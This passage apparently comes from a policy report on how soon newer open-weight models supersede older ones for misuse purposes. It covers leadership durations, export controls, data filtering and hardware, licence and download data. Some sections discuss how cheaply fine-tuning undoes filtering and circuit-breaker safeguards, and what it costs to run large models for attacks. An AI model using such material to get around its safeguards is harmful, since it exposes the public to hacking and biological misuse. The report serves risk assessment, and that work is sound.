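Some newer models overtook older ones by margins too small to mean much. Qwen2.5-72B passed Llama 3.1-405B by about a third of a point, while Epoch's error range typically extends about three points below a model's score. A modest fine-tune of the older model could also reverse such a narrow lead. If overtaking requires a margin of three points, the median wait over the 18 completed cases rises to about 90 days and the longest to 272 days. Epoch has not scored every open model, but including the missing ones could only shorten the wait for any model in the table.

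The tracker shows a similar result using a different index. By June 17, 2026, 23 of the 324 models it followed had set a record for open models. If its series begins in 2023, that is a new record every six to eight weeks on average. The other 301 models (93 percent) were already behind another open model in general ability on the day they came out, though some may still have been the best of their size or the best at one task.

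*How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows that an index can rank the wrong model first. Its automatic count ranked Solar Mini as the best open model in early 2024, ahead of stronger ones such as Mixtral 8x7B, because the index uses today's hard tests, on which early models all score near the bottom. The tracker's author removed Solar Mini by hand. Phi-4's two weeks in the lead in Epoch's scores also look doubtful, because small open models like it are more likely to have been trained for particular benchmarks. Without Phi-4, Qwen2.5-72B would have led for 98 days instead of 84.

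GLM-5.2 led open models in hacking for about six weeks in the summer of 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out. CAISI dates that release to June 16, while Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates it to June 22. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised by July 27, then beat GLM-5.2 in tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing exploits for the software behind the Chrome browser, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On AISI's simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, and two months later that model was still at the top of Epoch's hacking index for open models.

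Long leads remain possible. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index, among open and closed models together, for roughly a year after March 2023. No model since has stayed there for much more than three months. GPT-4 was closed, but an open model that far ahead of the rest could keep its lead longer than any model in the table, and its developer would have particular reason to worry about dangerous capabilities.

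### When the successor is the old model improved

Several of the new leaders in the table were built from older ones. Stable Beluga 2, which passed Llama 2-70B after two days, was a version of Llama 2-70B fine-tuned by the British company Stability AI. It was then the best open model by this index for 105 days, and during that time Meta could not have relied on a newer model to make the gain from fine-tuning irrelevant.

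R1 is a more serious case because DeepSeek made it by further training V3's base model, whose weights were already public. R1 scored 6.7 points higher than V3, the largest jump in the table. Nobody outside DeepSeek had its methods in December 2024, but a tester estimating how much a very capable team could improve V3 would have needed to allow for a gain of that size within a month.

GLM-5.3 repeated the pattern. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI wrote that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a developer adds after the model has learned from a large body of text. Z.AI announced the two models about two months apart. Such cases shorten a model's time in the lead, because a developer can produce a new leader without starting again. They also show how much more capability someone with enough money and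 skill can draw from released weights.

Between R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the open frontier rose by 11.7 points, or a little over 9 points a year. If outsiders improve a leading model more slowly than that, it may stay in front for the first few months, but it then falls further behind each year.

### Models for one graphics card

Most of the recent leaders are far too large for a home computer, so people with a single graphics card need a separate count. Epoch AI has taken 40 billion weights as the rough limit for an RTX 5090, a top gaming card costing under $2,500. Applying the same method to open models below that limit gives eight leaders between February 2023 and June 2025:

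- LLaMA-33B led for 215 days
- Mistral 7B for 1 day
- Qwen-14B for 35 days
- Yi-34B for 173 days
- Phi-3-small for 62 days
- Gemma 2 27B for 171 days
- Phi-4 for 180 days, until Mistral's Magistral Small came out

The median lead for small models is 171 days, about three times the figure for models of any size, and the longest is seven months. Both figures are probably too high because Epoch's published scores leave out several strong small models, including Qwen2.5-32B, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-20b, and some of these may have taken the lead earlier. The data support a lead of some months but are too sparse to show whether two months or six is typical.

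Another measurement confirms that small models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, passed the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on Epoch's index after 142 days. Epoch cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, for the same reason that Phi-4's high score is suspect.

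### What could slow the succession

Since DeepSeek-V3, every leader in the table has come from one of four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The pace of the last two years has therefore depended on a few companies that need a lot of computing power and face the same American export controls.

Those controls tightened on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) that a new US rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they could not import. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between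 its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

The 19 leads in the table average 61 days. As a rough estimate, if the four developers produce new leaders equally often and independently, halving only Moonshot's pace would reduce the combined rate by an eighth and lengthen the average lead to about 69 days. If all four slowed by half, the average would double to about four months, and the longest leads might approach ten months. The second case is more relevant because the rule applies to all four developers.

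Moonshot's forecast is for major releases, but many changes of leader have come from smaller ones. Kimi K2.6 came out 83 days after K2.5, and Z.AI moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without a new base model. Post-training also takes computing power, sometimes a lot, so the rule could slow these updates too, though probably by less. The rule is too recent for any effect to show in release dates.

A developer can also keep its best model closed. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and claimed that it rivalled the best American models (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). This is not new for Alibaba. Epoch's data list Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max as closed too, and Alibaba took the open lead in July 2025 with a different model.

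Meta's case is clearer. It produced four of the first ten leaders in the table and none after July 2024. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, with a score of 155.1. The best open model that day was GLM-5.1, at 149.9. If Meta had published the weights, Muse Spark would have led by about five points, a larger margin than Kimi K2.6 had over GLM-5.1 when it took the lead twelve days later. Chinese developers released the leading open models instead, and each model still held the lead only briefly. If several of those developers also stopped publishing weights at about the same time, there might be nobody to replace them.

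American open-weight developers are the most likely replacements, and their lag behind the closed frontier suggests how long they would take. Ergo came out 175 days behind that frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. If American open models keep trailing by 175 days, one of them will match Kimi's score 175 − 64 = 111 days after Kimi's weights came out, in late February 2027. Kimi's lead would then end after three to four months even if no Chinese developer released anything in the meantime. This estimate rests on a single American model, and it assumes that Amazon or a competitor will have another one ready by then and publish its weights.

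## When is a newer open model not a substitute for an older one?

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open-weight models in general ability, but by the figures of its own developer, Moonshot, it is not the best open model for breaking into software. It solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An attacker who wanted only that skill had no reason to switch from V4.1-Flash to K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek therefore could not have assumed that K3.1 Pro made later gains in V4.1-Flash irrelevant to the harm from hacking.

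### A successor with less hacking data

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily along the way, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data it used between pretraining and post-training, and in the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed that material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

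Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. For each task, a model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program with its defences switched on, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version with the security material left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, enough to put K3.1 Pro behind V4.1-Flash instead of ahead of it. K3 had solved only 33.3 percent, so K3.1 Pro still supersedes K3 for this purpose.

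V4.1-Flash's lead of under five points comes from one company's test and may not carry over to a whole attack. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. V4.1-Flash may therefore be better at writing an exploit, and K3.1 Pro better at working through a network.

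General rankings were also a poor guide to K3. It trailed the closed frontier by only about three months on Raschka's index. But NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the best American models averaged 28.5 steps on AISI's older simulated network, while K3 averaged 17.

### What filtering removes, and for how long

Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. A developer can also filter the pretraining data, which is where a model acquires most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public experiment on this. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on all the data and removed documents related to biological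 weapons from the data for the others.

Their filter began with a list of specialised terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. The strictest version discarded all the rest, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a gentler version sent the suspect documents to a small classifier, which readmitted those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

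O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a harder format, where the model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

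The researchers tested the filter by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. The models still resisted learning that material after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from those articles.

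The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues placed a relevant abstract before each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so giving it to the model may add little.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable training text. The test and its document collection cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling good material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars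 and a lot of expert time. For a subject like this one, the shortage of data probably protects the model more than the price of computing does.

Newer methods may make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. At one billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents.

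Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic or a general tendency such as rudeness, and that filtering did little for gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, as in attacking and defending software. K3.1 Pro's 81 percent suggests that removing security material late in training, while keeping the rest of the programming data, has only a limited effect. Tse and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capability.

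### How a filter changes the dates

In the earlier example, O would reach the danger threshold of 108 in month 8, but S arrives in month 5 with 112, so O's gains make no difference. Now suppose S's developer has filtered out the dangerous subject. S still scores 112 in general but only 103 in that subject, and outsiders raise the lower score by a point a month, so S reaches 108 in month 10. O still gets there in month 8, so its gains bring the danger forward by two months.

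| S in the dangerous domain | S reaches 108 in | O's gains bring the danger forward by |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, 112 on arrival | month 5 | nothing |
| Filtered to 103, gains 1 point a month | month 10 | 2 months |
| Filtered to 103, someone restores it to 112 in month 7 | month 7 | nothing |
| Filtered to 103, nobody improves it | never | the whole wait for another model that reaches 108 |

The better S's filter holds, the longer O's later gains matter. So if S's developer is responsible, O's developer should have looked further ahead. Filtering S still helps, because an unfiltered S would have brought the danger even sooner, in month 5. But O's developer can't assume both that later developers will be careful and that their models will replace O for harmful purposes. The best-known real case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator whose successor had sexual images filtered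 from its training data.

If the filtered S costs $100 to restore and the training text is freely available, the third row is likely, and the filter hardly affects O's horizon. If the text is scarce, the second or fourth row is more realistic. O's developer would need to know how the next company will filter its data, and companies rarely publish that. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

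### Models too large for the machine

A successor can also be out of reach because of its size. To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics cards or other chips that run it. The minimum is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each and can compress them to 4 with a modest loss of quality. Moonshot already trained K3 to work at about 4 bits from the start of its post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page. Its 2.8 trillion weights therefore need at least 1,400 gigabytes, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the published files take up 1,500 gigabytes. The RTX 5090, the gaming card in Epoch AI's comparison, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

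| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 7 GB | 1 |
| Epoch AI's rough limit for one card | 40 billion | 20 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | about 200 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek's largest | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives the size of DeepSeek's model. The card counts are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing.

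K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. Most of its layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, and each of these layers uses 16 of them per token. This saves computation, but the next token may need different experts, so the full set has to stay accessible. A home computer could keep them on disk. At 4 bits per weight, the active weights take up 52 gigabytes, so a fast disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds to supply them for one token. At that speed, an attack that needed 100,000 tokens would take about six days. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would speed this up, and some developers have reportedly run K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards.

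Size also affects who can improve a model. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer has to track how each one is changing. That is about 220 gigabytes for Phi-4, or three high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each, and about 45,000 gigabytes for K3, or 560 of the same chips. Other methods need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. A hobbyist who has improved a small model may therefore be unable to repeat the work on its much larger successor, which weakens the assumption that gains carry over.

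### Why size may not matter for long

Small models improve quickly too, so someone with one gaming card can wait for a small model as good as S. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such a model arrives 6 to 12 months after the best model of any kind reaches the same level. In the example, S arrives in month 5 with a score of 112. Open models were about three months behind closed ones at the time, so a closed model would have reached 112 in month 2, and a small open model would match it between months 8 and 14. O reaches 108 in month 8. For people with a single card, O's gains would therefore bring the danger forward by zero to six months, or by less if another small model passed 108 before reaching 112.

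This delay applies only if O is small. If O needs a rack of servers, a person with one gaming GPU can't run it either, and anyone who can run O could replace it with another model that needs a rack.

People can also rent the hardware. Three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each could hold K3 with some room to spare. At the $4 an hour per chip that Maiwald and colleagues assume, they would cost $96 an hour, or about $2,300 a day. A criminal who needs K3 for an afternoon would pay a few hundred dollars. GLM-5.3 built Epoch AI's Firefox attacks from published security fixes that users had not yet received. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which an organised gang and some individuals could afford.

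Paying a company that already runs the model is easier still. Before K3's weights came out, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko (2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that he expected large hosting platforms to offer it. But a host can see requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Someone who rents bare servers and installs the model avoids most of this, but has to do more technical work and leaves a payment trail. Hardware limits therefore matter most for people who have only a small machine and a strong reason to keep their activity on it, and are a minor obstacle for a well-funded attacker.

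### Licences and languages

A licence can stop a company from switching to a newer model. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to AI models and earns over $20 million a year has to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Other large commercial products have to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. A hosting company that dislikes these terms might keep offering an older model with a looser licence. Criminals have little reason to obey either licence, but the terms can affect misuse indirectly, because if fewer companies host the new model, people who can't run it themselves have fewer places to get it.

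Language could matter more for some harms. Suppose volunteers have fine-tuned O to write fluent Tagalog, and S is better in English but clumsy in Tagalog. A gang that sends scam messages to people in the Philippines would stay with O until S's Tagalog improved or someone gave S the same training. A test in English would miss this. Filters have a similar weakness, because a list of English terms won't catch the same dangerous information in another language. Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages as an unsolved problem. A successor filtered only in English could therefore still be a good substitute for people who use other languages.

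### Specialised biological models

General rankings leave out special-purpose models. Protein language models, for example, learn patterns in the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists use them to predict how mutations will affect a protein and to help design new proteins, and the same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous virus. A better chatbot does not replace such a model, though it might make the model easier to use.

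ESM-2, which appeared in 2023, is one of the most widely used protein models. The developers of two newer models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left data on many viruses out of their training, so these models may be better in general but not for work on viruses. Maiwald and colleagues measured how large this difference can become by training models of ESM-2's design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. As size increased, the models trained without viral proteins improved 99 percent as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral proteins, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent.

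A larger filtered model can therefore look like a clear improvement while barely improving in the domain people worry about. Rathi and Radford had found a similar pattern in text models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering had a larger effect as the models grew.

However, the filter was cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and it took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The data is mostly public, so the difficulty of getting it, which might protect a text model, is largely absent here. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become substantial for much larger models. They tested only one design, and they measured how well it predicted viral proteins, not whether it could cause harm.

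ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than several other protein models, so someone looking for the best tool may already have a better choice. But the 3-billion-weight version of ESM-2 needs only 6 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary gaming card, so hardware would not stop anyone from using or improving it. The developer of a protein model has to compare it with other protein models, and can't assume that they replace one another every two months as the leading chatbots do.

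### A test for substitution

A newer model, S, supersedes an older one, O, for a particular harm and a particular kind of user if it meets four conditions:

1. **Same harm.** S does at least as well as O on a test of that harm, counting the improvements that people have made to both.
2. **Same hardware.** S runs on a machine that the user already has or could realistically rent for this purpose.
3. **Comparable safeguards.** Getting past S's refusals and filters takes about as much skill, data and money as getting past O's.
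4. **Comparable cost.** The total price of adapting S and running it is not much higher than for O.

The answer can differ for each pair of models:

| Older and newer model | Use and user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Writing exploits, with a rack of servers | Passes, with 81 percent against 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro | Writing exploits, with a rack of servers | Narrowly fails on the harm itself |
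| Phi-4 and Kimi K3 | Any use, with one gaming card and no wish to rent | Fails on hardware |
| ESM-2 and ESM3-open | Predicting viral proteins | Depends on a direct comparison, before and after fine-tuning |

A developer choosing a horizon should use the longest wait for a substitute among the harms and users it is concerned about. That wait can be much longer than the time between one leading open model and the next, which has averaged 61 days. If each new leader had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the four conditions, independently of the others, only about 41 percent would meet all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The average wait would then be about 149 days.

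The independence assumption is too generous, because the same obstacle tends to recur. A company that filters one model will probably filter the next, and the leading models are unlikely to become small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. If the first successor isn't a substitute for one of these reasons, the second and third may not be either. An attacker with servers may still wait only a few months if the harm is one that nobody filters. If the subject is filtered and training data on it is scarce, the wait could last years.

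## How long do people keep using old open models?

People often keep using an open model long after a better one is released. Most of these users mean no harm, but they matter to a developer deciding how far ahead to look, because they produce many of the tools, fine-tuned versions and published methods that make an old model more capable. Judging from scientific papers and download counts, this work can continue for years, although customers who rent models from hosting services seem to switch to newer ones within months.

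### Use in science

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models, released from 2019 to 2023, through 108,514 papers that cited them. Authors often cite a model only as background, so Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether they had run the cited model or trained it further as part of their research, based on the sentences around each citation. The classifier found such use in 22,504 papers. Using a model to help write the paper did not count.

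A model's time to peak is the age at which the most papers use it. Its lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around that peak in which the number of papers using it stays at or above half the maximum. For example, if 40 papers use a model in its first year, 100 in its second, 60 in its third and 20 in its fourth, the peak comes in the second year. The count passes 50 between the first and second years and drops below 50 between the third and fourth, so the lifespan is about two years. Trišović fitted a smooth curve to each model's yearly counts to estimate dates that fall between those counts. Because lifespan is measured relative to each model's own peak, a model that only a few biologists use can have as long a lifespan as a famous one.

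Use of models released in 2019 peaked an average of 4.0 years after release. That average fell to 3.4 years for 2020 models, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. Across the sample, each later release year was associated with a 27 percent shorter time to peak use and a 23 percent shorter lifespan.

The fitted curves also give a rough estimate of when the lifespan ends, taken here as the point when use falls to half its peak. For the 2023 models, use at x years from the peak is about 1 − 0.45x² of its maximum. This equals one half at x ≈ 1.05, or about 2.6 years after release. The same calculation for the 2019 models gives nearly seven years.

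Even a peak at 18 months comes long after newer open models have surpassed most open leaders. None of the completed leads in Epoch AI's data lasted more than 144 days. On the curve for 2023 models, about 95 percent of the papers that used them came out after day 144. Papers come out some time after their experiments, but even if that delay were a year for every paper, more than half of the experiments would have taken place after day 144.

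The figures for models released in 2023 are the least reliable. Trišović counted papers up to the end of 2025, which gives only three yearly counts for those models, just enough to fit this kind of curve but not to test whether it fits well. When Trišović kept only models at least four years old, time to peak fell by 18 percent per release year instead of 27. Requiring three years of data also excludes Llama 3, DeepSeek's R1 and everything else released after 2023. Other gaps make the measured lifespans too short. Researchers may stop citing a model once its use becomes routine, and Trišović had to exclude the few models whose use was still rising.

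Trišović concludes that a model's release year predicts its lifespan much better than whether it is open. But 47 of the 49 models in the lifespan comparison were open, so the data hardly test this. One reason to expect a difference is that a company can shut down a closed model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language research published between 2018 and June 2026. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third used at least one that its developer has since shut down. Nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service, but a researcher who saved an open model's weights can keep running it for as long as the hardware lasts.

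Dong and colleagues also counted how often researchers use different open models. Meta's appear in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788. The most common size is 7 billion weights, used in 12,198 papers, usually as Llama 2 or an early Mistral model. These totals cover the whole period, so they favour models that came out early and don't show what researchers use today. But a few small, old models have a lot of published work behind them, and someone who wants to modify Llama 2 can look up thousands of earlier attempts.

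### What the download rankings count

Judging by Hugging Face's download rankings, people keep using old models for years. The site's analysis of January to August 2026 found no model published that year among the 25 most downloaded, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) adds that thirteen of the 25 date from 2022. Some of those may be older, because Hugging Face began storing creation dates only in March 2022 and gives earlier uploads that date.

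This exaggerates how much people rely on old models. A model released in June 2026 had been available for only weeks, while an old one could be downloaded throughout the period. The bigger problem is that programs do much of the downloading. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files, so a server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add many downloads without adding any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a tiny model from Meta. Developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, use automatic tests that keep downloading OPT-125M, but hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

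Many of the most downloaded models are also unlikely to be dangerous. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can find other sentences with a similar meaning. It can't write a scam message or an exploit, and even extensive fine-tuning is unlikely to make it dangerous. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads since the site began counting, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 percent.

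But small models are not always low-risk. By early 2025, the fifty most frequently fine-tuned models included a version of the protein model ESM-2 with only 35 million weights. A developer of biological models can't dismiss long use as low-risk just because the model is small.

Longpre and colleagues tried to make download counts more accurate by using Hugging Face's internal records to count no more than one download of a model per user per day. They also ignored downloads more than a year after the model's creation, on the grounds that better versions usually exist by then and that automatic processes account for most of the remaining downloads. This is a sensible way to find out which new models are popular, but it can't show how long people use a model, because it excludes everything after the first year, including any real use.

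Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator first released in 2022, got through the filter because somebody had uploaded it again. Among models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025, it had the second most downloads, with 2.4 percent of the total, behind DeepSeek's R1 with 2.8 percent. An archive copy had another 1.1 percent, so the two copies together beat R1. Some of these downloads were surely automatic too, even at one per user per day, but a 2022 image model is unlikely to have ranked so high if few people were using it.

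### Llama after Llama 4

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the best source on language models alone. It covers about 1,500 of the main open models and excludes embedding models and image generators. Llama is the natural test case because Meta released little else openly in the year after it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Total Llama downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, about 25 million a month, even though the family had not led the open models on Epoch AI's index since 2024. The true figure may be lower, because automatic downloads could have inflated the count in these months. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes only from their data up to July 2025.

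The absolute numbers are uncertain, so following one source over time is safer than comparing totals from two. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) count more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, which is more than Lambert and Brand find for all Llama models combined up to March 2026. Counts of derivatives also differ. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, while Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives more than 300,000.

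The newest and most capable models are often not the most downloaded. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says adoption of models from companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI tends to look like "a rounding error" beside Qwen's. Those two companies produced the last three leaders in Epoch AI's table. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights was the chat version of Llama 3.1-8B, released in July 2024. The top ten in that class still included Llama 2-7B, then almost three years old.

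An old model has had more time to build up a total, so Lambert and Brand devised a fairer comparison, the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t).

Here D(m, t) is model m's total downloads t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest total at the same age among popular models in the same size class, b. A model with a RAM of 2 at 90 days has twice as many downloads as the tenth-placed model had at the same age.

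| Model | RAM after 7 days | RAM at a later date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |
| DeepSeek OCR | 12.7 | 2.3 after 180 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b held its position for six months, even though other developers had released open models of similar capability within weeks. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, started well but faded. A falling RAM doesn't necessarily mean people have stopped downloading a model, though. The RAM of DeepSeek OCR, which reads text from images, fell from 6.1 at 60 days to 2.3 at 180 as its rivals were catching up. Over the last 90 of those days, it still gained 8.6 million downloads, or nearly 3 million a month, only slightly slower than in the month before.

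DeepSeek-V3.2 led open models on Epoch AI's index for 57 days, until Kimi K2.5 came out in late January 2026. At every age Lambert and Brand checked, up to 90 days, its downloads were below the tenth-place mark for its size. By late May it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total in its class. The tenth-highest total was 3.8 million, and the tenth-place mark at 90 days can't have been higher than that. So at least three-quarters of V3.2's downloads came when it was more than three months old and had already been surpassed. A jump that large probably includes some automated traffic, but if people dropped a model as soon as a better one appeared, one would expect downloads to fall.

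### Fine-tuned versions over time

For post-release gains, the number of people modifying a model matters more than the number downloading it. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent by February 2026, by which time Qwen's had risen to 69 percent. Hugging Face's summer analysis, as quoted by Constellation Research, reports 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. If both sources counted derivatives the same way, Llama's 11 percent would be about 30 a day, almost a year after its last major release. Their methods differ somewhat, so this is only a rough estimate.

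Figures for a whole family don't reveal which version people are modifying. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, looked at individual base models, the models that other people fine-tune. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations. In their version, the number of fine-tuned models that people have made from a base model t months after its release is

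c(t) = m (e^(λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

The terms are as follows:

- **m** sets the scale. Bhandari and colleagues fix it at 1.
- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It says how far through its career the model is.
- **λ**, relative fitness, is how attractive the model is compared with others. When Φ reaches 1 the total stops at e^λ − 1, so λ alone decides how many fine-tuned versions there will ever be.
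- **μ**, immediacy, sets the timing. The model is halfway up the S-curve when ln t = μ, which is e^μ months after release.
- **σ**, longevity, sets how spread out the process is. A larger σ means a longer tail.

Suppose two models both have λ = 7 and reach the halfway point after six months, but differ in σ.

| Months after release | Fine-tuned versions if σ = 0.5 | Fine-tuned versions if σ = 1 |
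|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | 613 | 198 |
| 24 | 1,074 | 613 |
| Eventually | 1,096 | 1,096 |

After six months, the two models have the same number of fine-tuned versions. After two years, people have almost finished fine-tuning the first, while 44 percent of the second model's versions are still to come. The second model's developer therefore has much more reason to choose a long horizon. To know this before release, it would need a good estimate of σ. The formula can't supply one, because fitting it requires data from after the release.

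The fits were also too poor to forecast with. Of the fifty most fine-tuned models, the formula failed on ten, including Llama 3.1-8B and several versions of Llama 3.2. All ten had come out in the second half of 2024, so there was little data to fit. Some of the other results are implausible. The published λ for Llama 2-7B is 17.2, which implies that people will eventually make about 30 million fine-tuned versions of it, yet Hugging Face hosted about 3 million models of every kind in August 2026. Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads. From 20 days of data, they predicted that R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, but Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million after sixteen months.

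The terms are still useful because they separate how popular a model becomes from how long the interest lasts. In the paper's data, just 52 of the 4,121 base models accounted for 80 percent of all the fine-tuned versions. Most open models therefore attract very little later work, and their developers would gain nothing from the extra effort of a long horizon. But a developer has to choose its margin before it knows which group its model will join. A large company with a strong small model should probably expect that model to be in the heavily fine-tuned group.

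### Rented models and self-hosted ones

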